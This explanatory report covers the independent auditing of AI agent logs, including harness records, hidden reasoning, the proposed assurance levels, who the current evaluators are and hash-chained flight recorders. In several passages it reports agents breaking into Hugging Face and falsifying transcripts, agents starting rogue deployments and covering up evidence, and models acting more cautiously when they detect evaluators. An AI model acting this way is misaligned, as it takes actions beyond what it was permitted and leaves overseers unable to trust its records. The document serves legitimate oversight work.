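# Independent Auditing of AI Agent Operations: Who Audits, How Logs Are Verified, and What Public Summaries Should Disclose

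## What AI agents record and what it means to audit them

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions through software tools, often over many steps. Agents edit code, query databases, make payments and send messages, and a run can last minutes or days. Each run leaves a log, the stored record of the agent's actions and their results. If someone later disputes what the agent did, the log is often the only evidence, because nobody watched every step. In an independent audit, a person or body outside the organisation that runs the agent (the operator) checks claims about the agent against such evidence and reports the result.

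A model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the software that connects it to the outside world. The harness sends the model an instruction and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, a request for one action, such as running a command. The harness carries out the action and sends back the result, and the cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call. The harness usually writes the log as well. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of such records, stresses that the account of a run therefore comes from the same software that controlled it, and that no second party confirms it.

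### The records of one short run

Suppose a firm asks an agent to add up its March invoices and email the total to a client. The agent reads `invoices.csv`, runs a script that prints 48,200, and emails that figure to the client. The harness, the mail server and the servers of the model provider (the company that hosts the model) each hold some record of this work.

| Step | Harness log | Model provider's copy | Mail server log |
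|---|---|---|---|
| Read the file | File name, time, contents | The model's request; the contents as the harness passed them on | Nothing |
| Run the script | Command, time, output | The model's request; the output as the harness passed it on | Nothing |
| Send the email | Recipient, text, confirmation | The model's request; the confirmation as the harness passed it on | Sending account, recipient, time of delivery |

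Harnesses vary in how much detail they keep. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a format in which each session has an identifier, the name and version of the harness, and a chronological list of events. A tool call is recorded as two events, one with its arguments (here, the recipient and text of the email) and one with its result, so an auditor could spot a call that never returned. The format makes naming the model optional, which is a weakness if an auditor later needs to know which model acted. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a research tool called TRACE that keeps much more. It attaches a logger to the harness, out of the agent's view, and stores the full text that the model received before each step, every tool definition and every change to files in the workspace. It also stores both the model name the researcher requested and the one the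 provider reported, because the model behind a product name can change over time.

The provider has a copy because every exchange between harness and model passes through its servers. This copy is useful to an auditor because the operator cannot edit it, but it may not last long. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, and approved customers can have their content excluded. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that under its equivalent arrangement, zero data retention, the company does not store prompts or responses after returning the answer. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had begun to require 30 days' retention from business customers of its most capable models, arguing that some attacks only become visible across many requests.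 OpenAI was testing a system meant to detect such patterns without keeping the data. Anthropic has since softened its rule so that customers with zero retention can store the data themselves or with certain cloud companies. Both firms designed these policies to catch misuse and protect privacy, and an auditor who arrives two months after a run may find that the provider no longer has any record of it.

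The mail server's record is narrower, but it is better evidence of what was emailed. It shows which account sent a message, to which address, and when, but contains nothing about the invoices or the script. In the worked example in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), the server also computes a fingerprint of every attachment, so an auditor can tell whether the file sent is the one named in the agent's log. However, if a person and the agent share an account, the record does not establish which of them sent the message. A firm also controls its own mail server, even though the agent does not.

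Nothing comparable exists for the file and the script. Unless the operator has installed a separate recorder on the machine, the harness is the only source for what the script printed, because the provider's copy of the output also came through the harness.

### Transcripts and the model's written reasoning

A transcript is the log of one agent run, in order. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists its usual contents in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*: the initial instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls, and the tools' outputs. A tool's output is stronger evidence than the commentary because it comes from the system that did the work, while the commentary is the model's own description. If the agent ends its run by writing "I checked the total twice", an auditor would need to look at the tool calls to see whether it did.

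The reasoning, also called the chain of thought, is text that many current models write before they act. If the email in the example went to the wrong client, the tool call would show the wrong address, and the reasoning might show whether the model had mixed up two names or chosen that address on purpose. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises agent developers to also log rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced each decision.

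Developers who build on the leading hosted models cannot fully follow that advice, because they never receive the raw reasoning text. OpenAI offers a summary on request, according to *Reasoning models* in its developer documentation. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a different model writes the summary, and the company's newest models return no reasoning text by default. Both companies can send an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the harness passes back with the next request so that the model can continue from it. An operator's log may therefore contain the complete reasoning in a form the operator cannot read.

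*Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced OpenAI's first reasoning model, explains why the company hides the raw reasoning from users. OpenAI wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of, for example, manipulation. It thought this would work only if the model could express its thoughts freely, so it did not want to train the reasoning to follow policy or show users the unpolished result. It also cited competitive advantage. Anthropic's stated reason is to prevent misuse. These reasons do not apply when an operator runs a model on its own machines. The openly downloadable gpt-oss returns its raw reasoning, as OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains. Whether a transcript contains the reasoning therefore depends mostly on who hosts the model, and an auditor who wants a hosted model's original reasoning has to get it from the provider.

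Auditors have to read even the original reasoning text with care. OpenAI's case for monitoring began with the assumption that the reasoning is legible and faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its decision. The reasoning is evidence about why an agent acted, but auditors need the tool calls and records kept elsewhere to establish what it did.

### What makes a check an audit

An audit is a check of a stated claim against evidence by someone independent of the party making the claim. For the invoice run, the claim might be that on 4 March the agent emailed the total to the client and to nobody else. An auditor can test a claim that specific, whereas no particular set of records would settle the claim "Our agent is safe." Zhao takes this approach from financial and other assurance engagements, where the practitioner asks at the outset whether suitable criteria exist and whether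 the necessary evidence is obtainable.

Independence distinguishes an audit from a company checking its own work. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, notes that some definitions make independence central because a conflict of interest can compromise the information an audit produces. He suggests using "evaluation" or "assurance" instead when the team that built a product also examines it. He adds that even a good audit only provides information, which regulators, customers or the public still have to act on.

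People use the word "audit" loosely, and three related activities are easy to confuse with an audit of an agent's operations. The first is testing before release, in which developers and outside evaluators give a model prepared tasks to estimate how it will behave. Such a test might show that the agent nearly always follows an instruction to write only to the client, but it cannot show whom the agent wrote to on 4 March. Diakopoulos counts these tests as "pre-deployment audits", whereas *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "auditing" to mean reconstructing what a system did from trustworthy evidence. Testing and auditing can draw on the same kind of records. AISI, for example, reads the transcripts of its own tests to check that the scores mean what they appear to mean.

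In live monitoring, a person or a program follows the agent's actions during the run and can block one before it takes effect, such as an email to an unknown address. Nian and colleagues explain the division of work by what is possible at each stage. Before deployment, a reviewer can inspect the code and settings but not the behaviour. While the agent runs, a monitor can observe and intervene, but only within the system it is attached to. Afterwards, an auditor can combine records from several systems but cannot recreate evidence that nobody captured. Good monitoring helps a later audit because its alerts and refusals are also records. However, the operator usually does the monitoring, and whether it worked may be in dispute.

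Internal audit comes closer to independent auditing. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit that examines a company's controls and reports directly to its board. The unit is designed to have unrestricted access to internal information, which few outsiders get, and listed companies and banks have had such units for decades. It is independent of the managers whose work it examines, but it still belongs to the company, even when the company hires outside auditors to do the job. A customer who doubts the firm's account of the 4 March email gains little from an internal audit unless someone outside the firm can check the audit.

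### Integrity, completeness and truth

An auditor who receives a log must establish that nobody has changed it since the harness wrote it (integrity), that it omits no relevant action (completeness), and that its entries were true when written.

Integrity is the easiest to test because a cryptographic hash function can compute a short string of fixed length, called a hash, from any amount of data. The hash serves as a fingerprint of the data. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns `hello` into 64 characters beginning `2cf24dba5fb0a30e`, and `Hello` into 64 characters beginning `185f8db32271fe25`. The same data always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash.

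Suppose the operator gives the auditor a hash of the invoice log on the day of the run, and an employee later changes the total in the log from 48,200 to 42,800. The hash of the altered file won't match the one the auditor holds, which reveals that the file was edited but not where. The operator must not be able to change the stored hash, since anyone who edits the log can also compute a new hash for the edited version. Some recorders apply the same idea entry by entry, which is called a hash chain.

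Now suppose that nobody edits anything, but the agent sent two emails on 4 March. The second sent the whole invoice file to a stranger, and the harness failed to record it. The log shows a file, a script and one email, the hash matches, and the claim that the agent wrote "to nobody else" appears true. Such gaps can occur without bad intent. Dai and colleagues found that a widely used harness, run exactly as released, rejects some of the model's replies and records neither the reply nor the rejection. The mail server's log would reveal the missing email because it shows two deliveries, while the agent's log shows one.

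Logs can also be incomplete in subtler ways. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that records a database query without its arguments or result, so an auditor knows that something happened but not what. In another of their examples, an agent tries to send an email, triggers a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval. A log that recorded only the final email would make this look like an ordinary run without problems.

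A log can also be false from the start. The script might crash and print no total, while the harness, through a fault or by design, records 48,200 as the script's output. The hash would again match, because the operator computed it from a log that already contained the false figure. The mail server would correctly confirm that an email went out, but that would not show whether the script produced the figure. The provider's copy may also contain 48,200 if the harness passed that figure to the model. The auditor would have to rerun the script on the original file or find a record of the crash that did not come from the harness.

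Kainan and Hershman note that a valid digital signature shows that a particular signer produced a record, but not whether the record includes every relevant fact or whether its contents are true. Accountants have long treated these as separate questions. Zhao points to the international auditing standard ISA 315, which distinguishes occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (the books include every event). To test occurrence, an auditor picks an entry in the log and looks for it in an outside record. To test completeness, the auditor starts with the outside record and looks for each of its events in the log. Both tests require an outside record, and for much of what agents do today there is none.

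The remaining questions are who should do this checking, how they can verify a log that the operator's own software wrote, and how much of the result the public should see. These became pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked on OpenAI's premises to reconstruct the attack, under terms that let the company redact non-public information from their report. They found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

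## Who audits AI agents: the Frontier AI Auditing proposal and present practice

OpenAI let investigators examine its agents after the Hugging Face break-in, on terms the two sides had agreed. Most outside checks on AI agents depend on this kind of permission. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed plan for a more dependable arrangement. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, released it in January alongside a new non-profit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Kahn (2026) reported at the launch, in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of a planned $13 million and meant to shape auditing standards without conducting audits itself.

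The paper has 48 authors. Some work for organisations that stand to gain if auditing grows, including evaluators, a product-testing company and an insurer. Not all 48 endorsed every claim.

### What the proposal means by an audit

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as an outside party rigorously verifying a developer's safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Verification means checking claims, which is what the invoice run needed. Evaluation covers any measurement or analysis of a system or the company behind it. The access requirement would be a large change, because in January most outside evaluators could see only what ordinary users see.

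The definition covers developers of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. It excludes the invoice firm, which only uses an agent. The proposal focuses on developers because they control how the models behave. It also argues that an audit of a firm further down the supply chain is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model. However, developers run many agents on their own computers, so they are operators too.

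"Frontier AI Auditing" calls for auditors to look at the whole company, since a correct finding about one system can mislead people about the rest. Two of its examples fit agents well. An auditor might approve the public product while the company's own staff use an internal version with much broader permissions. Or the company might give an agent a new tool after the audit, so the agent in use is no longer the one the auditor tested. Auditors should therefore state the conditions each conclusion depends on, and the conclusion should lapse when those conditions change.

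### The four assurance levels

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) expresses how confident an auditor is in a conclusion, favorable or not. For example, an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are poor. Higher levels require more time and access, and leave less to be taken on trust. The costs below are the proposal's rough estimates.

| Level | Duration and cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor should catch | What may escape |
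|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system, its reasoning text, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documentation | Any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Samples of logs, records of computing use, past incidents, safety documents, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; policies that staff ignore | Sophisticated fraud; problems outside the sample |
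| AAL-3, high | Several years, continuously; several million dollars a year | All models, detailed logs, safety-related internal communications, any area of concern | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus hardware and unannounced site inspections | Deliberate deception by a well-resourced company | Entirely new evasion methods; compromised hardware suppliers |

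At AAL-1 the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2 the auditor checks statements against direct evidence, for example by repeating some of the company's own tests and confirming that staff followed the release procedure. The auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. At AAL-3 the auditor has enough continuous access to confirm that the company disclosed every large training run. AAL-4 draws on arms control and could be used to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

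Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. That group might include, for example, any company that had produced a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year. They expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time of writing, though both might become possible in 2027 with heavy investment.

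These recommendations would do little to settle a dispute over a single run. An AAL-1 auditor would not normally read the log of the 4 March email, and an AAL-2 auditor would see it only if it fell in the sample. Frontier AI Auditing asks for logs with cryptographic proof of their origin only at AAL-3, and for tamper-evident logging across the company's infrastructure only at AAL-4. It also proposes extra reviews after serious incidents, and a disputed run would probably need one of those.

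The levels also mainly grade how well an audit resists deception by the company, but an agent can deceive the company too. In January, "Frontier AI Auditing" estimated that AI systems were at least a few months away from very sophisticated scheming to undermine audits. By July, OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of some of their transcripts. The agents may not have been trying to deceive auditors, but an honest company could now unknowingly give an auditor false records. An AAL-2 auditor who assumes the company is acting in good faith would still have to test whether the logs are true.

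### An overseer for the auditors

The proposal uses financial auditing as both its model and its main warning. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so the firm was auditing work it had helped to design. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of listed companies.

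Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit for AI. It would set standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work and revoke accreditation. It could ask a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access to test its quality. It could also fine auditors or refer serious violations for enforcement. A government would give final approval to its standards, but the body would not be a government agency, so it could pay salaries that compete with industry. To guard against capture, many of its board members would come from outside both AI and auditing, and several governments could have the power to appoint and remove them.

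"Frontier AI Auditing" also proposes rules for auditors. A lead auditor should own no shares in the company, payment should not depend on the findings, and people who move between companies and auditors should observe a cooling-off period. No single client should supply a material share of an auditor's revenue. Other professions often set that limit at 10% or 15%, but according to the paper, AI may need a higher one because there are so few frontier developers.

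An overseer with enforcement powers would need legislation. Until then, "Frontier AI Auditing" relies on pressure from customers, investors and insurers, and on voluntary standards such as AEF-1, which asks evaluators to disclose their identity, scope, access and any limits on publication. An Illinois law will require large developers to hire independent auditors from 2028. Even an established overseer does not guarantee good audits. PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly criticised accountants for ticking boxes in ways that risk missing systemic problems.

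### Who does the work now

For the moment, non-profits and government institutes examine the developers, while accounting and certification firms examine the businesses that deploy agents.

| Auditor or evaluator | Who pays | What they see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, sometimes with Redwood Research staff | Donors, plus a small EU contract | From a single company report to employee-like access | Depends on the agreement; some give the company a veto |
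| Apollo Research | Generally the client, at market rates | At OpenAI, training, testing and internal use, within agreed limits | Public reports, including an account of those limits |
| UK AISI and US CAISI | Their governments | Models before release, sometimes with reasoning text and internal documents | Some methods and findings; AISI publishes more than most |
| Accounting and certification firms | The firm under review | Policies, controls and samples of records | Usually a certificate, or a report for customers only |

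METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US non-profit, appears most often in this work. However, in a statement about its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude, METR said that nobody should consider it to have audited either model. Under non-disclosure agreements, it had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and there was no formal expectation that the results would influence a release. METR also lacked the access for a proper evaluation. OpenAI had not let it train GPT-4 further for specific tasks or given it the version that was eventually released.

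METR is in a much stronger position now. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researchers had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to information about how staff used them. METR explains, in posts reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, that each company could approve which of its non-public evidence appeared but had no editorial control. The report concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge, but could not have made them very robust.

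Anthropic has since given METR more access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team began to receive employee-like access in October and will publish the results of its risk assessments. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms, which let Anthropic veto publication. METR still describes its work as evaluations, incident investigations and assessments, but under Brundage and colleagues' definition, its review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk was one of the first AAL-1 audits.

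OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of the assessments, in which six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for attempts by models to subvert the company's control over them or their successors. They will examine training, tests and internal use, under rules that limit what they can see. Apollo secured the right to explain those limits publicly, which should help readers judge what the findings leave out. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests, which measure behaviour such as deception. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's September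 pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, has mostly contributed people to these joint projects. Its researcher Ryan Greenblatt worked on the Hugging Face investigation under contract to METR, according to the statement reprinted by beSpacific (2026). A Redwood employee also spent three weeks testing OpenAI's agent monitoring with a colleague from METR.

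Government institutes have steadier funding. According to Brundage and colleagues, AISI has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has substantially less. Both test models before release, and developers have fixed problems the institutes found. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless want private organisations to do most of the auditing, under public supervision. They doubt that governments can hire enough specialists or keep pace with the technology, and they do not want one institution to hold all the power over AI oversight.

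None of these bodies is likely to visit the invoice firm. The firm could instead commission a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines a company's controls over areas such as security and confidentiality, or seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Either way, it chooses and pays its own auditor. A careful reviewer could establish that the firm keeps its agents' logs and restricts who can edit them. That would make a later audit easier, but it would not show what the agent emailed on 4 March.

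Schemes designed for agents, such as AIUC-1 from the AI Underwriting Company, are newer and have an insurer's backing. Brundage and colleagues expect insurers to offer better terms to businesses that choose audited models. An insurer has good reason to want accurate audits, since it pays when something goes wrong. The AI Underwriting Company also donates to AVERI, and Brundage told Kahn that the company values auditing for checking compliance with the standards it writes. It therefore has a commercial interest in demand for audits as well as in their accuracy.

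### Payment and other ties

METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. It does not need the companies' fees, since its *Updates* report commitments of about $71 million over six months in 2026. But METR makes heavy use of free access to the companies' models, and a theft in March gave an idea of what this access is worth. Over three weeks, an attacker used one stolen METR credential to run up about $600,000 in charges, all against free credit from a developer. Cash would be easier to replace than access to unreleased models, which only the developers can provide. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators who depend on future access may feel pressure to soften their findings.

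Apollo Research takes the opposite view of fees in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It generally asks clients to pay a fair market price because it wants evaluation to become a functioning industry like older ones. It refuses payment that depends on the outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from the companies it evaluates. These rules remove the most obvious incentives to favor a client, but a paid evaluator still has reason to want another contract.

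AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts free model use from several developers. It has also taken donations from the developers' current non-executive employees, which METR would have to turn down. Brundage and colleagues want auditing to move away from direct payment by audited companies, and they called for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Insurers could pay, or the industry could fund a common pool through a levy. Brundage has also suggested letting companies pay for an audit but not choose the auditor. This would address the most obvious problem by preventing companies from seeking out a lenient auditor, though it would work better if there were more auditors to choose from.

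Evaluators can have social as well as financial ties to AI companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from work on Anthropic. Gyges also argues that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, a criticism that applies to every voluntary arrangement described here, however scrupulous the evaluator.

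### Access to records

An auditor's financial and personal ties matter little if the auditor never sees the relevant logs. In July, METR outlined what outsiders would need to investigate an agent's behaviour after an incident, including access and rules for sharing their findings. In October, it argued that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour and that companies should treat the tools that record agents' activity as security-critical infrastructure.

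MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* recounts that Apollo proposed in July extending outside access to a model's training. Outsiders would examine intermediate versions of the model, its training data and transcripts, and the developer's response to warning signs. Apollo is concerned that bad behaviour can appear during training and be hidden by the time of release. It tested versions of an OpenAI model and found that, in one scenario about breaking a promise, the rate at which the model sided with the system that scored it, against the developer's preferences, rose from 40% in an earlier version to 87% in a later one.

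Companies worry that auditors will leak their secrets, and auditors worry that companies will train their models on the test questions. MINT Lab describes how AVERI and Google DeepMind tried to solve both problems in the summer of 2026. They put Google's model and AVERI's questions, both encrypted, into a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot read. Both sides approved the code in advance, and the hardware attested that the approved code was running. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. It gave Google a confidential report and took no payment, and neither side published a score.

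The pilot was a real evaluation of a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but it was small enough to fit on a single processor. AVERI could not inspect some of Google's code, and it had to rely on Google's own services to sign and check the hardware's attestation. A similar arrangement might let an auditor search confidential agent transcripts without taking copies, but it would not show whether the company had put all of the transcripts into the enclave. Brundage and colleagues suggest that if a company refuses access to records without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors already do.

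### Private access to staff

Employees may know about a missing log that no search would find. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that giving an auditor a million documents achieves as little as giving them none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. At the start of 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no engagement with non-profits or government institutes in which outsiders' access to people had gone beyond one staff interview. They propose that auditors interview staff across the company from AAL-2 upwards and use whistleblowing channels.

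An interview is of limited use if the employee fears the consequences of speaking. Frontier AI Auditing cites Boeing, where some employees certified aircraft on behalf of the US regulator. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, it emerged that 39% of these employees had perceived undue pressure from management and 29% had feared consequences for reporting safety concerns. An auditor who speaks to engineers only in front of their managers, or only to engineers the company chose, may hear little about such problems.

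Evaluators who work inside a company benefit from meeting staff informally, but they may also grow too close to them. Chiodo expects embedded auditors to make friends at staff drinks and then find it hard to criticise their hosts. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Brundage and colleagues note that US regulators place inspectors on site at large banks and nuclear plants. But unlike a bank, which cannot send its regulator away, an AI company can end a voluntary agreement.

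### The auditor's own security

An auditor that collects transcripts from several developers becomes an attractive target for attackers. METR can hold unreleased models' outputs and hidden reasoning text. METR (2026) explained in February that it restricts the most sensitive information to the researchers directly involved, who refer to it by codename. It also has a SOC 2 Type I certification, which covers the design of an organisation's controls at one point in time but does not test whether they work over a longer period.

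In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. One was a $600,000 theft that began in March, when a researcher ran agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in an AI-written app silently disabled the login check, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. The attacker took a key to publicly available models and used it for three weeks. METR didn't notice, partly because its own tests routinely use very large amounts of computing and partly because nobody was paying a bill that would have shown the increase.

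The May incident came closer to exposing the material an auditor most needs to protect. METR's public website for viewing transcripts had a bug that could have given outsiders access to unpublished data, and the site's database mistakenly contained some output from sensitive models. Attackers were probing METR's systems at the time and had interacted with the vulnerable part of the site, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug. An independent security researcher reported it to METR and received a reward.

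METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. An outside security firm checked its findings on the March theft and made its own assessment. METR has since separated its public services from its internal systems, hired a head of security and begun monitoring its keys for unusual use. METR deserves credit for publishing the details, but developers could reasonably cite the May incident as a reason to keep transcripts in-house. An auditor that agrees to this relies on the developer's computers to search the developer's records, so better security at the auditor would also make it more independent.

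### Too few auditors, and unsettled methods

Many people doubt that auditors can keep pace with the companies. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that the specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI. They estimated that Apollo had 15 to 20, so the six people it is sending to OpenAI would be a large part of a team that size. AI companies also hire from the same small pool and can pay more.

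When Kahn raised the shortage of people, Brundage suggested combining people from different fields. A team might include accounting firm staff, security testers, researchers from an AI safety non-profit and an academic. The paper also proposes a training and accreditation scheme, which could draw on graduate students and other researchers, and more automation of routine checks. These measures could plausibly address the shortage, at least for AAL-1 and AAL-2, but bigger teams would not help much if nobody knew how to measure what they were auditing.

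Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, raises that objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" has run ahead of the science, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies rarely make structured claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute. Tests can also mislead. In August, the non-profit Transluce reported that models answered somewhat more cautiously when they believed they were talking to an employee of an AI company. Newer models no longer reveal in their reasoning that they have recognised the person, as older ones sometimes did.

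Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial answer by asking developers to state safety claims that evaluators can verify or falsify. This would give auditors something definite to check, although it would not supply the missing science for claims about what a future model might do. Claims about what an agent has already done are easier to check. An auditor can find out whether an agent emailed a client on 4 March without a theory of AI risk, and the auditor's presence could not have influenced the agent because no auditor was there when it acted. To check such claims, the auditor needs a log that nobody has altered since the agent acted.

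## Sealing a log with hashes: the Agent Flight Recorder

An operator can make later edits to a log detectable by giving an outsider a hash of it soon after the agent acts. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, September 2026) describes a system that does this automatically during long runs. The prototype, about 1,500 lines of Python, intercepts and records each tool call, and regularly publishes a single hash of everything recorded so far.

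Bindschaedler and colleagues designed the recorder for disputes in which nobody trusts the operator's own files. In one of their examples, a company's agent passes a task to another company's agent, harm results, and the two companies disagree about whether anyone authorised the action. The recorder's components come from earlier work on secure logs. The researchers adapted them to agents and measured the result, and they claim no new cryptography.

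### What the recorder writes down

The recorder stores each action as an event with eight fields. The last column shows what each field might contain for the invoice email of 4 March.

| Field | Contents | The invoice email |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The action the model proposed | Email 48,200 to the client |
| Policy evaluation | The automatic rules that checked it, their verdicts and their version | Recipient on the approved list; allowed |
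| Human approval | Who approved it, when, and what they saw | None required |
| Execution | The exact call that ran | The message as the harness sent it |
| Effects | The result, response or error | The mail server's confirmation |
| Context provenance | Hashes of the sources used, earlier outputs, and the environment | Hash of `invoices.csv`; live system |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent software and its tools | Hashes of the harness and email tool |
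| Delegation provenance | Which other agent asked for the action, and with what authority | None |

The model's proposed action and the executed action have separate fields, so an auditor can see whether they differ. The approval field is weaker evidence if it contains only text the software filled in, so the paper recommends adding the approver's digital signature on that specific action.

The recorder deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that reasoning text varies between models and raises privacy and intellectual property problems, and that providers may forbid customers to log it. An auditor who wants to know why an agent chose the wrong recipient would need another source.

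Fixed fields also make a log easier to search. One question in a simulated incident was which rule had checked a destructive command. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, one of them relevant, while a search of the structured fields returned only the relevant one. The researchers wrote both the incident and the questions. They also compared their system with a plain log file, so a commercial logging product might do just as well.

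### From an event to an anchor

Before hashing an event, the recorder has to turn it into a fixed sequence of bytes. One program might write the total as 48200 and another as 4.82e4, or they might list the eight fields in different orders. Both versions describe the same event but have different hashes, so an unaltered log could fail a check. The recorder therefore uses deterministic CBOR, a binary format whose rules fix the order of the fields and the encoding of each number.

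Each event has two parts. The payload is the full content, which the recorder can encrypt and store separately. The record is a short entry containing the payload's hash, a sequence number, the hash of the previous record, and a few details in clear text, such as the tool's name and the time. The later steps use only the records, so the operator can seal the log without exposing any email text.

The link from each record to the one before it makes the log a hash chain. In the late 1990s, Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* used such a chain to protect logs on computers that an intruder might take over. In their scheme, the computer also has a secret key for authenticating entries. After each entry, it replaces the key with the key's hash and destroys the old key. An intruder cannot recover earlier keys from the current one, and so cannot forge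 earlier entries. However, an operator who controls the computer from the start could keep a copy of the first key.

The Flight Recorder relies on publication instead. After a set number of events, it closes a batch (the paper calls this an epoch) and builds a Merkle tree over the records. It hashes the records' hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash remains. This is the Merkle root, M_t, where t is the number of the batch. The recorder combines it with the previous batch's result:

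`R_t = H(M_t || R_{t-1})`

H is the hash function SHA-256, and `||` means joining two values end to end. For the first batch, 32 zero bytes replace the missing earlier result. Each batch root R_t depends on the one before it, so an operator who deletes a whole batch leaves a visible gap. The recorder then sends R_t to a public blockchain along with a hash of the previous batch root, and this published value is called the anchor.

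### Tampering with a four-entry log

Suppose the invoice run produced four entries and the recorder sealed them as its first batch. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Contents | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read `invoices.csv` | `0000` | `7c1e` |
| 2 | Ran the script; output 48,200 | `7c1e` | `a94b` |
| 3 | Emailed 48,200 to the client | `a94b` | `03d8` |
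| 4 | Moved `invoices.csv` to the archive | `03d8` | `e5f2` |

To build the tree, the recorder hashes entries 1 and 2 together to get `d3d0` and entries 3 and 4 together to get `48c6`. It hashes those two values to get the Merkle root, `f21b`. Combining the root with zeros gives the batch root, `6e09`, which the recorder sends to the client as an anchor. (The client stands in for the blockchain here, since any outsider will do.)

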